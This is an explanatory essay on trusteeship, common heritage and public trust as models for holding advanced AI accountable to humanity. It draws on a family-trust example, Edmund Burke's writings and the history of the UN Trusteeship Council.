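# Trusteeship and common heritage as models for the control of advanced AI

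## What it means to hold advanced AI in trust

A trustee is a person or body that holds property or power and must use it for someone else's benefit. The idea was first developed for family money and land, and politicians and diplomats later applied it to public office and whole territories. Some researchers, campaigners and AI companies now apply it to advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general AI systems and the more capable ones they expect to follow. Under their proposals, whoever controls these systems would have to use that control for the benefit of all humanity and answer to someone for it. A related principle in international law, the common heritage of mankind, goes further by barring any state or person from owning certain areas or resources, which some body instead manages for everyone.

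The proposals respond to a concentration of control. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It lists the five largest developers of frontier systems as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI (Berker, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*, 2026). In November the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained of power with virtually no checks and no accountability (The Straits Times, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*).

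When a company decides to train or release a system that may affect everyone, company law by default favors deciding on behalf of its stockholders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a corporation's directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. A trust would change on whose behalf the company decides, and the easiest way to see how is to look at an ordinary family trust.

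### From a family trust to an AI system

Suppose Ruth leaves £50,000 in her will to her brother Daniel, to pay for her daughter Maya's education, with anything left over going to Maya at 25. Ruth is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust and fixes its terms. Daniel is the trustee and Maya is the beneficiary. The £50,000 is the trust property, and Ruth's instructions for it are the terms. The bank treats Daniel as the owner. Estates Gazette gives the usual description of a trustee as the legal owner but not the beneficial owner. If Daniel spends £5,000 of the fund on a car, Maya can go to court, which can order him to put the money back and can replace him.

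Lawyers disagree about whether a trust divides ownership. Swadling argues in *Trusts and Ownership* that English law has no concept of ownership, only rights, and that a trust does not divide those either. If he is right, calling humanity the "true owner" of AI achieves little unless the holder has a duty that someone can enforce.

Now change the example one element at a time.

Under English law, Daniel could also create a trust without Ruth, by declaring that he holds £50,000 of his own money for Maya. He must make clear that he is binding himself; if he says only that he means to do right by her, he has created no trust and can change his mind. An AI company could likewise declare a trust over what it owns. But its decisions may also put strangers at risk, and those strangers never gave it the power to make such decisions for them. Some people also doubt that the property was ever wholly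 the company's. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers train their models on the written and visual output of much of humanity. Hale (2026), in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*, reports on a plan for public ownership from the US senator Bernie Sanders, who talks of taking back what was stolen. This claim to ownership needs its own argument, since the author of a textbook does not usually own what readers build with it.

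Suppose Ruth's money is instead for the 4,000 children of a town, £12.50 each. When Daniel takes his £5,000, each child loses £1.25, and no family will hire a lawyer over that. The families also disagree about how he should spend the rest. Both problems grow with eight billion beneficiaries, who cannot meet to instruct the trustee or forgive him. Nor can they agree to wind up the trust, as adults who are together entitled to a whole fund can do in English law. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could speak for the beneficiaries, but somebody would still have to oblige the companies to listen to it.

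Ruth's terms now also cover Maya's future children, who do not exist yet. Courts can handle this on a small scale. A judge can appoint someone to speak for the unborn, and English law limits most new private trusts to 125 years. With AI, the interests of the living and the unborn may conflict. A patient who is dying today gains from the early release of a system that speeds up drug research. Later generations would bear much of the loss if that release went badly wrong, and they cannot choose or dismiss whoever speaks for them.

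Daniel's accounts show whether £5,000 is missing. If he held an AI system in trust instead of money, they wouldn't show whether he had been reckless in releasing a model, and experts might well disagree over whether he had. Repayment may also be impossible. An October 2026 opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for a harm afterwards, which no one can do after a catastrophe. The ordinary remedies for breach of trust have the same limitation. A trust over advanced AI would need an enforcer who hears of a decision before the trustee carries it out and can stop it.

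### Four things a trustee could hold

"Holding AI" can mean holding any of four things, and at present they are often in different hands.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the system. Copying costs almost nothing, so a trustee controls the weights only while it keeps them secret, and one theft can end that control permanently.

Computing capacity is physical and scarce, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. A trust over such a developer's weights would therefore leave the chips with owners who have no duty to humanity under the trust.

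Directors and executives normally hold the power to decide on training and release. A trust can hold part of that power without owning any chips. Anthropic, for example, created a class of shares held by a trust, which elects some of the company's directors. For people worried mainly about dangerous systems, this power is probably the most important thing to hold in trust.

Of the four, income is the closest to Ruth's £50,000 and the most popular politically. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a survey in which 69% supported forcing the companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a smaller scheme, described in *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026). Anthropic would put 5% of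 its shares into a "public benefit fund", and its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it had yet to announce. Shareholders had yet to approve the plan. The fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which makes it closer to Daniel's good intentions than to Ruth's will. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. That would be a gift rather than a trust, because the recipients could sell the shares the next day.

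A right to income also gives the public no control over other decisions. If the public owned half of a company's shares but had no votes, it would receive part of the profit from a release it might have wanted to prevent.

### Why a trust needs an enforcer

The leading English case concerns the will of Ann Cracherode, who left the residue of her estate to the Bishop of Durham in trust for such "objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the Court of Chancery to declare the gift invalid (VanHofwegen, *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*). In 1804 the judge, Sir William Grant, found for Morice because "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust" (quoted in Morris, 2020, *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*). Benevolence and liberality cover almost any kindly use of money, so no court could tell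 whether the bishop had strayed from them. Nobody had the right to ask a court to decide, either. Grant held that a trust must have somebody in whose favour the court can order performance, a rule that lawyers call the beneficiary principle.

A bare promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity is much like Cracherode's gift, in that the purpose is very broad and the holder decides what falls within it.

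Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule. A trust for a purpose such as relieving poverty can be valid without named beneficiaries and in quite general words, because a public official, the Attorney General in England or a state's attorney general in the United States, can sue on the public's behalf. This deals with the problem of the 4,000 children, since one officer with a budget takes the place of 4,000 families with £1.25 each at stake. But enforcement then depends on whether the officer chooses to act.

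A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. English courts treat most purpose trusts as void unless the purpose is charitable, but Morris discusses some exceptions. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left £50 a year for the upkeep of his black mare, and the court upheld the gift because the person due to inherit the rest of the estate could complain of misuse. The legal scholar L. McKay later pointed out a flaw in this reasoning, which is that the person inheriting the rest is better off if nobody spends anything on the horse. In *Re Denley* (1969), a deed set land aside as a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees. Mr Justice Goff upheld it because the employees were identifiable and had standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court. He added that the benefit to them must not be too remote or indirect. Someone who benefits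 from a well-run AI company only because no disaster happens would struggle to meet that test. Morris thinks Goff was wrong even about the employees.

Statutes in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands instead recognise an enforcer, a person with no interest in the property whose job is to hold the trustee to the trust's purpose. David Hayton, a trusts scholar, defends the principle that somebody must be able to enforce a trust, but that it need not be a beneficiary. Morris objects that the enforcer may neglect the job or collude with the trustee, so the settlor needs a second enforcer to watch the first, and so on without end. He also cites Kelvin Low, who asks why the enforcer shouldn't be made the trustee if the enforcer is the more reliable of the two.

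Neither objection seems decisive. An attorney general has no personal interest in a charity's funds either, and the regress stops with an official who answers to voters or a legislature. As for Low's question, running a thing and checking on it are separate jobs, and no one checks a person who does both. The objections do show that the choice of enforcer is very important, because one whom the trustee selects, pays or can dismiss adds very little oversight. That choice matters directly for AI because Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under the common law of Delaware, and humanity cannot appear in court to enforce it.

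### Common heritage, public trust and their neighbours

Two further legal ideas put someone in a position like a trustee's without any settlor. Under the public trust doctrine, a government holds certain resources for the public and may not give them away or allow their ruin; the classic examples are navigable waters and the land beneath them. Common heritage applies between states, and its best-known example is the deep seabed. Both ideas fit AI badly because companies built today's AI systems and own them, whereas the waters and the seabed existed before anyone claimed them. A government or a treaty would therefore first have to take something away from those companies.

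In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for state ownership on the ground that oligarchs should not hold such a weapon. But a state that owns an AI company can sell it or turn it to military use, and citizens who object must generally wait for an election. The public trust doctrine adds a duty that citizens can enforce in court. This duty would still be needed if several states shared ownership. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought compares a joint project to build human-level AI with regulated private firms, and expects less racing under the joint project but also a danger that power will be concentrated and abused.

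Regulation leaves the company with its owners and limits what it may do. The Common Dreams piece calls for licences, independent tests before deployment and legal authority to halt dangerous work. A company can obey every such rule and still pursue profit wherever no rule applies, while a trustee owes its duty there too. But a regulator can have inspectors and penalties from the start, while a trust for humanity would have to create them. Regulation and trusteeship can work together. The commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is neither regulation nor trusteeship. According to The National, it encourages internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee, but it is voluntary.

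Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to copy. People sometimes call the result a commons, but Garrido-Merchán distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is open access, as in Garrett Hardin's pasture, where every herder may graze as many animals as he likes until the grass is gone. The other is a resource that a defined community governs by its own rules, as Elinor Ostrom found in long-lived fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Common heritage is a commons in Ostrom's sense, while open release is closer to Hardin's pasture. Since copying weights does not use them up, the worry with open release is that nobody can call back a dangerous model.

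| Arrangement | Who holds | For whom | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | A trustee, usually the settlor's choice | Named people | Those people |
| Charitable trust | Trustees | A public purpose | A public official |
| Other purpose trust | Trustees | A stated purpose | An enforcer, where the law allows one |
| Public trust | A government | Its public | Citizens or officials, in court |
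| Common heritage | No owner; an international body manages | All humanity | Mainly states, under a treaty |
| State ownership | A government | Whatever its policy favours | Voters |
| Regulation | The company | Its shareholders, within the rules | The regulator |
| Open release | Anyone with a copy | Whoever uses it | Almost nobody |

### Five questions for any holder

The labels in the table can mislead, because a body may call itself a trust and lack most of what Maya had. Five questions get behind the name:

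- Who appoints the holder?
- What does the holder owe, and to whom?
- Who can complain to a court, or to some other body with power to act?
- Who can remove the holder?
- When does the holding end?

Each of these questions has an answer in Ruth's trust. Ruth appointed Daniel. He has a fiduciary duty to Maya, which means he must put her interests first and use the money honestly and carefully for her education. Maya can complain, a court can remove him, and the trust ends when she turns 25.

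The same questions apply to a chief executive who announces that he runs his AI company for all humanity and makes no other arrangement. The board appointed him and can dismiss him, and the shareholders elect the board. He decides what the announcement means and so what he owes humanity. No member of the public can sue him over it. The announcement has no end date, but he can withdraw it at any time.

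## Edmund Burke on representatives and companies as trustees

Edmund Burke (1729–1797), an Irish-born politician and writer, sat in the British House of Commons for almost thirty years and used the idea of a trust in two different arguments. He told the voters of Bristol that he should be free to act for their good even against their wishes. He also argued, about the East India Company, which governed much of India, that anyone who holds power over other people must answer for how they use it.

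### Bristol, 1774 to 1780

In November 1774 Bristol elected two members of Parliament, Burke and the radical Henry Cruger. Cruger told the voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke spoke next and disagreed. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), he said that a member should give his constituents' wishes great weight and put their interest before his own, but that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". A member who gave up that judgment to please them would, he argued, be betraying them.

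Burke had two independent reasons for thinking that representatives should follow their own judgment rather than their constituents' instructions. He thought lawmaking depended on reasoning, so it was absurd for one group to hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, reached the conclusion. He also thought Parliament should seek the good of the whole nation, and that the member for Bristol should oppose Bristol whenever its interest clashed with everyone else's.

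Over the next six years he supported freer trade for Ireland, although Bristol's merchants feared Irish competition. He backed the repeal of parts of a 1699 law under which a Catholic priest could go to prison for life for saying mass. He also supported a bill to let judges, instead of creditors, decide how long a debtor stayed in prison. By the 1780 election many voters had lost patience with him, and in his *Speech at the Guildhall in Bristol* (1780) Burke answered their complaints, including the fair complaint that he had visited the city in only two of the six years. "I did not obey your instructions", he told them, explaining that he had looked instead to the opinions he and they would have to hold in five years.

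Burke could claim that events had already proved him right on Ireland. Parliament had refused modest concessions, then conceded almost everything after some 40,000 Irishmen took up arms without the Crown's permission. But a trustee who appeals to what people will think in five years is hard to contradict at the time, whether or not he turns out to be right.

Burke did listen to Bristol. He presented the city's petition against the debtors' bill, asked the government's lawyer to write an explanation of it, and had the debate put off for a week to deal with objections. Anti-Catholic riots then stopped Parliament's business, and the bill was lost. He told the voters that he regretted its loss because people who should have been free might have spent another year in prison.

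Burke withdrew from the Bristol election on 9 September 1780, once he could see that he would lose. According to the introduction to a modern edition of his 1774 speech, his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat, which he kept until he retired in 1794. Bristol's voters could therefore stop Burke from representing them but could not remove him from Parliament.

### The East India Company's power as a trust

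In a speech on 1 December 1783, Burke said that the East India Company, a trading corporation with shareholders in London, collected £7 million a year in Indian revenue, commanded 60,000 soldiers and ruled thirty million people. He was supporting a bill by Charles James Fox, the foreign secretary, that would have handed the government of the Company's territories to seven commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents replied that the Company had paid for its charter, and that Parliament had no right to take away what it had sold. They also suspected Fox of wanting to give the appointments to his own party.

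Burke conceded that the Company held its rights lawfully and had paid for them honestly, but he denied that this freed it from Parliament's control. Unlike Magna Carta, which limited power, the Company's charter created it. He argued that because people are naturally equal, anyone who holds power over others must ultimately use it for their benefit, and so holds it in trust. "It is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable", he said, and a trust should end altogether when the holder departs substantially from its purpose. Although Parliament had sold the Company its authority, he argued, it had no right to sell its own duty of control.

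Burke's argument about the East India Company applies only partly to AI developers. It implies that a developer owes something to the strangers its decisions put at risk. But Burke could easily argue that the Company should answer to Parliament, because Parliament had granted its powers. AI developers hold no such grant, since they built or bought what they own. A legislature can still regulate them, but it would have to justify doing so on grounds other than taking back a power it had lent.

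Burke thought abuse justified taking power away only under four conditions: the matter at stake was important, the abuse was serious, it was habitual, and the organisation was incapable of curing it. Even then, he said, Parliament held its own power in trust and would have to justify the change by governing better. Anyone who wants a government to take over an AI company faces the same test.

Burke spent much of the speech trying to show that the Company met all four conditions. He accused it of breaking every treaty it had made, and accused Warren Hastings, its governor-general in Bengal, of auctioning the province's estates soon after a famine. A less dramatic charge concerned record-keeping. Under a plan of 1772, provincial councils had to record their reasons and disagreements, so a careful reader in London could follow their work. Hastings later replaced them with a committee in Calcutta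 and told its members that they need not record dissents. According to Burke, accounts that had filled volumes then shrank to a few headings on a single sheet. A holder who controls the records can escape oversight without openly defying anyone, and an AI developer that alone has the results of its safety tests is in much the same position.

The Commons passed Fox's bill, but the Lords rejected it after King George III let it be known that he would treat its supporters as his enemies. A weaker law in 1784 left the Company in place under a government board. In 1787 Burke persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The trial opened in February 1788 and took seven years, though the court sat on fewer than 150 days. In April 1795 the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge, with only 29 peers voting.

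Burke overstated parts of his case. In 1783 he accused Hastings of selling a whole people, the Rohillas, to destruction for £400,000, but in 1786 the Commons declined to charge Hastings over it. The trial forced a powerful official to defend his conduct in public, but it was a very poor way to enforce a trust. The verdict came ten years after Hastings left India, a conviction would have returned nothing to the people he had allegedly wronged, and no Indian could have started the case.

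### People with no vote anywhere

Burke had appointed himself to speak for those Indians. Politicians of his day called speaking for people who had not chosen you "virtual representation", and they used the idea to argue that growing towns with no members of Parliament had no grievance. In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), Burke defined it as a sharing of interests and feelings between a group and those who act in its name, "though the trustees are not actually chosen by them". He thought it often worked better than election, since people may choose the wrong man but seldom mistake a common interest.

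In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin explained why this seemed reasonable to Burke. He thought of interests as few, broad and objective, such as the interest of trade or of farming. Birmingham had no member of its own, but a law that hurt trade would hurt Bristol as well, and Bristol's members would object.

Burke wrote that virtual representation would not last without some basis in actual representation, so somebody who shares the interest must have a vote somewhere. Irish Catholics had no such basis, because an act of 1728 had taken the vote from all of them, and no member anywhere in Ireland needed their support. Burke called their situation the direct contrary of representation. He believed that some landlords refused to let land to Catholics because Protestant tenants brought votes with them. He recalled that in the 1760s the authorities had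 treated local disturbances as plots against the state, at a time when candidates for Parliament "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared" the Catholics they accused. The American colonists had a similar complaint, since Parliament could tax them without taxing a single British voter. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People*, an essay on these two cases, suggests that scholars of racial and ethnic politics may find Burke a surprising ally.

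With AI, virtual representation protects only some interests. A farmer in Kenya can't vote in the United States, but he benefits if American voters, who also want to avoid a catastrophe, press their government to prevent one. He can't rely on them to decide who receives the income from AI or whose jobs it replaces, because his interests may conflict with theirs on these questions. Future generations, who have no vote anywhere, depend on how much the living care about them.

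### Trustees and delegates

Political scientists call someone like Cruger a delegate, a representative who follows constituents' instructions. A trustee in Burke's sense follows his or her own judgment of what is good for them. Pitkin thought neither extreme was really representation, because someone who only carries out orders isn't acting for anyone, and someone who ignores people's wishes is merely looking after them. On her account, representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to them. A representative may sometimes go against their wishes, but then owes them a good explanation of how this serves their interest, and should not be constantly at odds with them.

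Andrew Rehfeld, in *Representation Rethought* (2009), argued that the two labels run together three separate questions:

- Does the representative seek the good of the whole, or of one part?
- Does the representative rely on his or her own judgment, or on someone else's?
- How strongly does the representative respond to sanctions, such as losing the next election?

Representatives can differ in whose good they seek, whose judgment they rely on and whether they respond to sanctions, which makes eight possible kinds. The Burke of 1774 sought the good of the nation, relied on his own judgment and took little notice of sanctions. A typical delegate seeks the good of the constituency, takes its word for what that is, and worries about re-election. Other combinations are possible. Voters could instruct a member to do whatever *they* think best for the whole country, and a member could use independent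 judgment to benefit only one town. Burke himself shifted between national and local interests. In 1774 he told Bristol that the nation came first, but in 1780 he defended himself partly by saying that he had served Bristol's own interest better than its voters had understood it.

### A release that most people oppose

Suppose trustees have the final say over releases at an AI company. They believe a new model would save many lives in places with few doctors, at a small risk. A survey in twenty countries finds that 65% of people oppose the release. Each trustee wants what is best for humanity as a whole, so they differ only on Rehfeld's other two questions.

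A delegate votes against the release, although she thinks this is a mistake. Her main difficulty is knowing what her instructions are. People who answered one survey question might have accepted a release to hospitals only, or one after another year of tests, if asked. A survey in twenty countries also gives her no instructions from people in other countries.

A Burkean trustee voting on whether to publish a model's weights asks why people object. If they have noticed a danger that she missed, she changes her mind. Otherwise she votes for the release, publishes her reasons and expects people to agree with her in five years. Overriding public opinion is riskier here than it was for Burke in Bristol, because Parliament could reverse a bad law on Irish trade, but no later trustee can recall published weights.

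A trustee who faces re-election may share the Burkean's opinion and still vote differently. If the election is in three months and the benefits of the release will take two years to appear, she will probably look for a reason to delay. If the benefits will appear before the election, she will vote for the release. The threat of losing her post gives her a reason to take the public seriously, but it also makes her vote depend on when the election falls. The threat has no effect on anything she can hide from the voters.

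In the reverse case, the public wants the model and the trustees think it dangerous. The delegate must then vote for a release that she expects to do great harm, which makes following instructions look much less attractive. A reasonable rule for handling the two cases differently could let trustees refuse a release on their own judgment but require some form of public consent to go ahead against strong opposition. A company that was wrong to wait can usually still release the model later, though too late for some of the patients it would have saved. The rule would also leave open the objection from paternalism, that trustees should not overrule adults for their own good.

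### Asking the public for instructions

AI developers have sometimes tried to find out what instructions the public would give. In the best-known attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own constitution, and put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

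Anthropic then trained one model on each list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The organisers still had some discretion at each step, when they chose whom to ask, removed some statements, merged others and reworded the results for training.

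The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to experiment with democratic methods. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about the rules for its models, and changed some where people disagreed with them.

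In Burke's terms, these companies have asked for opinions but kept the decision for themselves. Participants could not make either company follow the result. The companies asked them how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to train or release a more powerful system.

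## The United Nations Trusteeship Council

Between 1947 and 1994 the Trusteeship Council, a United Nations body of governments, supervised the rule of eleven territories in Africa and the Pacific. Each "trust territory" had an administering state, such as Britain in Tanganyika or the United States in the Marshall Islands, which was supposed to govern for the inhabitants' benefit and prepare them to govern themselves. Burke had wanted people who rule strangers to answer to somebody else, and these states had to report to the Council every year. The Council could question them, hear complaints about them and send visitors to the territories, but it could not give them orders.

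### From mandates to trust territories

After the First World War, the victors governed Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire under "mandates" from the League of Nations instead of annexing them. Article 22 of the League's Covenant (reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine* collection) called the well-being and development of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilization". The article placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", which assumed that whole peoples could be treated much as a court treats a child. Critics of tutelage reject that assumption.

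The terms of a mandate depended on how advanced the drafters thought a people was. Some communities formerly under Turkish rule received provisional recognition as independent nations, and their wishes were to count heavily in the choice of the state that would advise them. In Central Africa the governing state took full charge, subject to a ban on abuses such as the slave trade. The states given South West Africa, now Namibia, and some Pacific islands could run them as "integral portions" of their own territory. Every state with a mandate had to report to the League each year, and a permanent commission examined the reports. The commission never visited a territory, and it accepted inhabitants' petitions only through the government they were complaining about.

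The UN Charter of 1945 kept the annual report and added visits and direct petitions. Its Chapter XII sets out the trusteeship system, and Chapter XIII creates the Council to supervise it.

### What the administering state could block

A territory could enter the system only through a trusteeship agreement, and the state that already held the territory had to agree to the terms and any later changes. A government that refused to sign kept the territory, whereas Daniel, in the family trust described earlier, could not have kept the £50,000 if he had refused to be Maya's trustee. The inhabitants had no right to sign or refuse the agreement. The Charter allowed the UN itself to administer a territory, but no agreement ever provided for this.

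Article 76 lists four aims: international peace and security, the inhabitants' advancement towards "self-government or independence as may be appropriate", human rights, and equal commercial treatment for all UN members. The phrase "as may be appropriate" left plenty of room for delay. Only Italian-administered Somaliland had a date for independence from the start, ten years after its trusteeship agreement took effect.

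The Charter divided the Council's seats equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not. The Council decided by a simple majority. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947), a tied proposal went to a second vote and failed if that vote was also tied. In the late 1950s the Council had fourteen members, so the seven administering states could defeat any proposal by voting together, including proposals to supervise them more strictly, though they didn't always do so.

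Each year the administering state answered a questionnaire on political, economic, social and educational conditions. The Council wrote the questions, which made it harder for the state to leave out an awkward subject altogether. A representative of the state then answered questions in person, and the Council adopted recommendations. But the government under review supplied much of the evidence and was free to ignore the recommendations.

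Petitions gave the Council another source of information. Anyone could send one directly to the UN Secretary-General, whether or not they lived in the territory. The Council's staff circulated even anonymous petitions. The Council normally refused complaints about court judgments and about disputes that the administering state's courts could hear, but it would consider a complaint that a law conflicted with the Charter or the trusteeship agreement.

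The weakness was that Article 87 of the Charter has the Council examine petitions "in consultation with the administering authority". In 1955 France banned a nationalist party in the Cameroons, the Union des Populations du Cameroun, and then declined to consider petitions from it. In December 1957 Britain also said it would make no comments on the party's recent petitions. The United Nations' *Article 87*, an official record of the Council's practice from 1957 to 1959, reports that 82 petitions went unexamined at a single session as a result. A government could therefore ban a party and keep the Council from examining its members' complaints.

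The number of petitions was a separate problem. Between July 1957 and August 1959, a committee sorted 13,639 communications and classed most as being about "general problems", so these got no individual answer. According to a later United Nations record, the Council left 295 petitions unexamined at one session because no representatives of the administering states were there to discuss them. The Soviet delegate complained that examination had become "a mere formality", because the Council often just referred petitioners to the administering state's reply.

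Petitioners could also ask to speak. The Council granted eleven of fifteen requests for a hearing between 1957 and 1959. The four it refused all concerned the French Cameroons, and two of those failed by seven votes to six.

The Council sent small visiting missions to each region about every three years, at the UN's expense. The 1957 mission to East Africa had two members from administering states and two from other states. It spent 40 days in Tanganyika, a territory about four times the size of the United Kingdom. Missions could collect petitions on the spot, which helped people who could not reach New York. However, the administering state had to agree to the dates of a mission and to any special investigation, and the Council carried out no special investigations in those three years.

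### Togoland's petitions and votes

The Ewe people of West Africa used most of these procedures. About a million of them lived in Britain's Gold Coast colony and the neighbouring trust territories of British and French Togoland. A United Nations catalogue lists a petition from the All-Ewe Conference dated 10 April 1947. That December their representative, Sylvanus Olympio, asked the Council to put the two parts of Eweland under one administration. He spoke in French and English, according to the notes on the United Nations' film of the hearing, *Trusteeship Council 2nd Session* (1947).

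According to a petitioner's later statement to a United Nations committee, the Council accepted that most Ewes wanted unification and that Britain and France were offering too little. But it could only ask them to do better. Britain and France set up a joint consultative commission, and Olympio's party complained about how France ran the commission's elections. In *The Ewe problem*, the UN General Assembly recommended that France investigate the complaint itself and report back.

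Unification also had opponents. A 1951 document in US State Department files argued that it would mainly benefit the Gold Coast's leaders and that the other inhabitants of French Togoland had clearly rejected it.

With the Gold Coast about to become independent as Ghana, Britain held a plebiscite in British Togoland on 9 May 1956 under UN supervision. Voters could join the new country or stay separate under trusteeship for the time being. Immediate union with French Togoland was not on the ballot. About 83% of registered voters took part, and 93,095 people, 58% of those who voted, chose Ghana. Graphic Online's *UN Trusteeship system and Western Togoland* reports that non-Ewe voters in the north overwhelmingly supported union, while the Ewe districts of Ho and Kpandu voted for separation.

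A UN visiting mission had advised counting the plebiscite votes in British Togoland separately in four areas, as Graphic Online's *The brouhaha over Togoland Plebiscite* recounts, but the whole territory joined Ghana. *The future of Togoland under British administration*, the General Assembly's resolution on the result, notes the UN commissioner's finding that the vote was free, impartial and fair. That finding can be right even though the people whose petitions started the process lost. Someone had to decide which group's majority would count, and a worldwide vote on AI would raise the same problem.

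France tried to end its own trusteeship with a referendum later in 1956, but the General Assembly refused to accept the result, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)*. France then allowed in a UN commission, and in April 1958 a UN commissioner supervised new elections. Olympio's party won them, and French Togoland became independent as Togo in April 1960, with Olympio as its leader. The UN had more power here than in the dispute over the consultative commission, because France wanted to be released from the trusteeship agreement and only the Assembly could release it.

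### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The Charter let an administering state have all or part of a territory designated a "strategic area". Supervision of that area then passed from the General Assembly to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The United States obtained this status for its Pacific islands in 1947, so it could veto any Security Council decision on its own conduct there. Its agreement also let it close areas for security reasons and decide how much supervision applied inside them. The Trusteeship Council still examined reports and petitions from the islands, but it had even less power there than in other trust territories.

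The United States began testing nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands in 1946. On 1 March 1954, a test at Bikini Atoll produced a far larger explosion than its designers expected, and radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands. The following month, more than a hundred Marshallese petitioned the UN for an immediate end to the tests. If that was impossible, they asked for better precautions and payment for the land and possessions they had lost.

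The Council quickly took up the petition, within three months. The Soviet Union and India wanted stronger action, but the majority only recommended precautions and compensation, and accepted that the United States might continue testing, which it did until 1958. Article 76 required the administering state to promote the islanders' advancement, but it listed peace and security first, and the United States defended the tests on those grounds.

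The petition may have made the United States more careful, and it put the islanders' injuries on an international record. But it failed in its main request, even though the petitioners were few, easy to identify and plainly harmed. Many people affected by an AI release would find it much harder to show who had harmed them.

### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 21 square kilometres, was a trust territory under Australia, Britain and New Zealand, and Australia handled its day-to-day government. The three governments also owned the business that mined the island's phosphate, which farmers in Australia and New Zealand used as fertiliser. A trustee in an ordinary family trust would normally need permission to buy from the trust at a price the trustee had set. Nauruans complained to the Council that they were paid too little for the phosphate and that mining was turning the interior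 of the island into bare rock pinnacles. Members of the Council raised both matters repeatedly, but Nauru became independent in January 1968 without a settlement on repairing the land.

In 1989 Nauru sued Australia in the International Court of Justice for the cost of restoring land mined before July 1967. Australia argued that the UN had ended the trusteeship without reserving any such claim, and that it couldn't be sued without its partners, Britain and New Zealand. In 1992 the Court rejected both arguments and allowed the main claim to go ahead. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand each contributed A$12 million towards that sum.

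Nauru did better than Cameroon had in 1963. Cameroon had asked the Court to declare that Britain had misgoverned part of its trust territory, and the Court declined because the trusteeship was over and a declaration would have had no practical effect. Nauru wanted money and could show a continuing loss. But it could sue only because it had become a state and Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. By the time of the settlement, the mining had been going on for almost ninety years.

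### South West Africa

South Africa had held the mandate for South West Africa since 1920. It asked to annex the territory in 1946, and when the General Assembly refused, it declined to sign a trusteeship agreement. It later stopped sending reports, arguing that the League's powers of supervision had ended when the League did.

In December 1949 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, among other questions, whether South Africa could change the territory's international status and, if not, who could. The Court answered in 1950 that the mandate continued, that South Africa still had to report and forward petitions, and that it could not change the status alone. But it held that South Africa had no legal duty to accept trusteeship. The opinion was advisory, and South Africa ignored it. The Assembly set up a committee to do the work of the League's commission without South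 Africa's help. In a 1956 opinion, reproduced in the WorldCourts database, the Court noted South Africa's refusal to cooperate and held that the committee could hear petitioners in person.

A further judgment was unlikely to add much unless it was binding. The mandate let League members take disputes with South Africa to court, so in 1960 two former members, Ethiopia and Liberia, sued. They argued that apartheid, a system of racial segregation and white rule, violated South Africa's duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being. In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it had jurisdiction.

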